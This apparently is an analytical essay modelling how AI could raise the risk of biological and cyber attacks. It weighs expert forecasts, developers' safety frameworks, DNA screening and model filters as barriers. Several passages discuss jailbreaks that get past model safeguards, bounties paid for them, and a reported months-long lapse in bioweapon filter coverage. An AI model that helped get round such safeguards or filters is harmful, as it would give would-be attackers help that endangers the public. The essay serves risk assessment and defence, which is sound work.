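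So the 74% of novices who fail at this stage include some who fail through their own mistakes, without anyone stopping them. This distinction matters because an AI planning assistant could prevent such mistakes without making the police any less effective. Righetti nevertheless keeps the success rate the same in the AI scenario, because he assumes that better planning would cancel out the lower ability of the people AI newly enables. If novices' success rate rose to 40% instead, the yearly risk would be 1.6%.

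### Cancelling a sevenfold rise

Reducing attempts alone would return the risk to its level before AI only if attempts fell to a seventh in every group. For science graduates, the rate would have to fall from 0.06 per million to about 0.008. That is less than a third of the rate before AI, so preventing AI from tempting anyone new would not be enough.

Making more attempts fail would also require a large change. The share of able biologists who fail outside the laboratory would have to rise from 35% to 91%, and the share of everyone else from 74% to 96%. If the number of attempts also halved, these shares would only need to rise to 82% for biologists and 93% for everyone else.

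Few of the measures that researchers have evaluated in the field come close to being sufficient. The police operations against attack-for-hire services cut attacks by 20% to 40% for a few weeks. The American airport measures of 1973 would have been more than sufficient, since attempts and the hijackers' success rate each fell by about 80%, but they relied on every hijacker having to pass through an airport. The nearest equivalent for viruses is the companies that make DNA to order, many of which check orders for dangerous sequences. When Righetti wrote, American guidelines on these checks were not legally binding, and some companies didn't check at all.

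### Other people's numbers

Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed Righetti's model and entered their own figures. Their median estimate of the yearly risk rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. This provides only limited support for the model because the reviewers had read his reasoning and estimates first, which he acknowledges may have anchored them, and some reviewers' ranges did not overlap.

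Williams and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger survey in 2025 of 46 experts and 22 forecasters, who gave their views without seeing Righetti's. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists on a troubleshooting test. It fell back to 0.4% if governments also made DNA screening mandatory and developers put safeguards on their models.

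The experts therefore thought that two measures could undo more than 90% of the increase. The same proportional cut would lower Righetti's 1.05% to 0.28%, still nearly twice his starting figure. Nobody has tested whether the measures would work that well. Safeguards would also achieve less if an open-weight model could give the same help.

Earlier forecasts in this field give reason for caution. In a 2005 survey by the American senator Richard Lugar, experts estimated a 50% chance of an attack with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five years. Whether that happened depends on the definition, because insurgents in Iraq added chlorine to truck bombs in 2007. But no terrorist group has killed large numbers of people with such a weapon since the survey. If the chance of that had been 50% in every five-year period, the chance of going 20 years without it would have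 been about 6%. So the experts were probably too pessimistic about attacks on the scale most people have in mind. Today's forecasts could still be right, because AI is changing the conditions that made the earlier ones too high.

### Attackers and attempts online

Cyberattacks are common enough to provide real data. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, from December 2025, contains nine models, each for one type of attack. Every model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. Attackers and attempts are separate factors because one criminal may try hundreds of times.

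The researchers first estimated yearly losses with little or no use of AI. They then asked how each factor would change as AI improved on two tests of hacking skill. Nine security experts gave estimates for one of the models, in two rounds with a discussion in between, and AI systems simulating experts gave estimates more widely. With 2025 AI, expected losses rose in seven of the nine models, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

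The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about chances of success. Some of this is unavoidable, because a probability can't exceed 100% while the number of attackers could grow a hundredfold. But many social and organizational conditions, such as fear, reputation and distrust, mainly affect the number of attackers and attempts, where the estimates are weakest.

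Ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, shows why the factors need separate estimates. Many gangs lend their software to outside affiliates in return for a share of the ransom. Gangs have reason to vet newcomers, who could be undercover police officers. If vetting is the main barrier to beginners, better hacking advice from AI would make existing affiliates more successful without adding many new ones. But if AI can write the software itself, beginners can avoid vetting by working without a gang.

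Because the starting estimates draw on records of past attacks, they also reflect unlisted inhibiting conditions that criminals faced in those years, such as fear of arrest and the tedium of running servers. If one of these conditions weakens for a reason unrelated to AI's test scores, the forecast will be too low.

### What developers' frameworks count

Companies' safety policies seldom contain numbers like these. Most use if-then rules, under which the company adds safeguards or delays release if a model shows a dangerous ability. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Such a trigger depends on what the model can do, regardless of how many people want to use it for an attack.

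*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded 12 companies' policies in December 2025 against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 policies on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of the criteria alone does not explain the low scores. The grades cover written commitments, which may differ from what companies do.

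Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Without a defined limit, it is hard to judge how far a company can rely on an outside barrier such as DNA screening. A company that set a limit of, say, a 0.1% yearly chance of a catastrophe could work out how much screening would have to contribute, and would have to act if screening fell short. A company that promises only to avoid "severe" risk can't do this calculation, and outsiders can't check whether it has kept its promise.

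In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic takes it as given that individuals and small groups sometimes attempt mass murder, for motives that may never become known. It cites Righetti for the view that AI could make biological and chemical attacks more likely, and admits it is uncertain about attackers' skills. It plans to watch for changes in the number of potential attackers, but its discussion of this threat gives no rate of attempts.

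Effort plays a larger part in Anthropic's argument. The company expects a non-expert to need guidance over weeks or months, with dozens of questions. Its main concern is therefore a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that keeps working on many questions without making the answers worse. Anthropic acknowledges that the argument would be weaker if someone could get a complete plan in one sitting.

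In Anthropic's analysis, outside barriers matter most in the choice of threats. Anthropic leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons mainly because access to materials limits them more than knowledge does. It gives chemical weapons lower priority partly because a catastrophe would probably take many smaller attacks, which would give the authorities chances to notice. Both judgements are reasonable, but they rely on inhibiting conditions without quantifying them, and nobody has the stated job of checking that the conditions still hold.

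Decisions about newer models still rest largely on capability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a revised threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The company later concluded that its model Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise needed to make such weapons. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment, found that this conclusion depends mostly on the model's failures in tests with human participants, such as poor strategic judgement and a lack of expert-level ideas. The next model may not fail in the same ways. According to Axios, Anthropic has already said that its most concrete tests no longer detect improvements in its models. Once tests cannot show that a model is incapable, the case for releasing it must rest on safeguards and on barriers outside the company, so the evidence for those barriers will matter more.

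### Starting from the attack

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, takes the opposite approach. In a pre-mortem, analysts assume that a disaster has happened and try to explain how. Stephen Casper, Antonia Juelich (who interviewed the former Boko Haram members) and their colleagues examine how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a first major attack. They finish with two imagined scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions.

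Righetti's model is better for judging how likely an attack is, because even a convincing story about one attack can't show how many similar plots would fail, and readers tend to think an event more likely once they can picture it. The pre-mortem is better for showing who could have acted differently, which multiplying averages leaves out. The two approaches can be combined, because many mistakes that enable an attack involve removing an inhibiting condition or failing to notice that it has gone. An analyst could identify the inhibiting condition that each mistake in a pre-mortem would damage, then estimate how much the attack rate would rise.

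### A template for one threat

The template below does this for the threat Righetti considers, a biological attack by one person or a very small group. The letters refer to the formula for rare attacks.

| Inhibiting condition | Evidence for it | What AI could do to it | Sign that it is failing | Who watches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly anyone wants to start an epidemic (*w*) | Very few known attempts, though records miss some | Feed a grievance, or make the method better known | More foiled plots of this kind | Police and intelligence agencies |
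| Other weapons are easier (*a*) | European terrorists in 2024 used arson, bombs, knives and guns, as Kempkey and colleagues report | Make biology cheaper compared with bombs | Plotters switch from explosives to biology | Police; terrorism researchers |
| Most people give up (*a*) | Righetti's estimate that 8% of those who work for a month last a year | Shorten the work, or encourage the user to continue | Novices in trials succeed within three months | Independent evaluators |
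| Laboratory work is hard (*c*) | Most novices failed in the 2025 trial | Give better advice, or run automated equipment | Trials find a gap of ten percentage points | Independent evaluators |
| Hosted models refuse to help (*c*) | Few lasting jailbreaks known to Anthropic | Open-weight models catch up | Filters missing on some traffic; jailbreaks sell for more | Developers; outside assessors |
| DNA sellers check orders (*s*) | Screening exists but has gaps | Help a buyer seem legitimate | Authorised test orders get through | Sellers; governments |
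| Other people notice (*s*) | Officials found an illegal laboratory in California through a building violation | Replace accomplices and advisers | Police discover plots later | Nobody in particular |

The last row has the weakest protection. Family, neighbours and colleagues have exposed plots before, but no agency measures how often they do notice one, so a decline could go undetected for years. Police forces could record, at very little cost, what first led them to each plot and how far it had progressed.

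Kempkey and colleagues think AI agents may narrow the gap between planning and carrying out an attack as they gain access to purchasing systems, robotics and networked infrastructure. Such an agent could affect several rows at once by shortening the work, reducing the need for skill and removing the need for helpers. An analyst who assumed that the rows fail independently would then underestimate the danger.

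The fifth row has had the closest attention. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a jailbreak that works across many questions, and looks for signs that such methods fetch more on the black market. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* adds that in October 2026 the company finished an automated system meant to find at least as many weaknesses in its weapons filters as all its outside testers together. These checks test whether a filter can be beaten, but not whether it is switched on everywhere. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's filters did not cover these chats for 11 months. The users were contractors, so the lapse may have added little risk, but anyone relying on the filters would have overestimated their coverage.

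The analyst next gives each condition a value and sees what happens when one fails. Suppose, using invented figures, that filters withhold three-quarters of the laboratory help in Righetti's scenario, and that better DNA screening halves the share of able people who succeed outside the laboratory.

| Yearly chance of an epidemic | Screening as it is now | Better screening |
|---|---|---|
| Without filters | 1.1% | 0.6% |
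| With filters | 0.4% | 0.2% |

With both measures, the risk is only slightly above the pre-AI level of 0.16%, but with either one alone it is about three times that level or more.

### An excuse to do less?

Safety advocates may worry, with some reason, that a developer will use such a table to justify weaker safeguards. With current screening, filters prevent 0.7 percentage points of risk, but better screening would reduce that to 0.35, so a company could argue that its filters are no longer worth up to 5% of the cost of running a model. The values are also uncertain enough for a company to pick convenient ones. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, puts the responsibility on developers, writing that whether someone can misuse an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on the developers' safeguards and how they test them.

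But DNA sellers could reason the same way and drop screening because filters have made it less valuable. If both sides dropped their safeguards, the risk would be higher than either expected. This is a reason to document the dependence and to stop either side from relying on the other without checking.

Developers could still rely on outside conditions if the analysis left them out. Anthropic, for example, relied on the difficulty of getting nuclear materials when it decided which weapons to study. Such an assumption is easier to challenge when the threat model lists it with a source and the person responsible for monitoring it.

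Some rules would make the excuse harder to use. A developer should get credit for an outside condition only if someone independent measures it, and the credit should be based on the pessimistic end of the estimate. The credit should expire unless someone renews the evidence, and the developer should state beforehand what it will do if the condition fails. That statement could have legal force in California, where a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation is still unclear.

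Under these rules, developers would get little credit for how few people want to start an epidemic. Righetti's estimate of how often biologists would attempt it could be ten times too low, and it might take decades to find out. Developers would get more credit for banks freezing suspicious transfers, because banks see thousands of fraud attempts a year and could tell within months if the freezes had stopped working.
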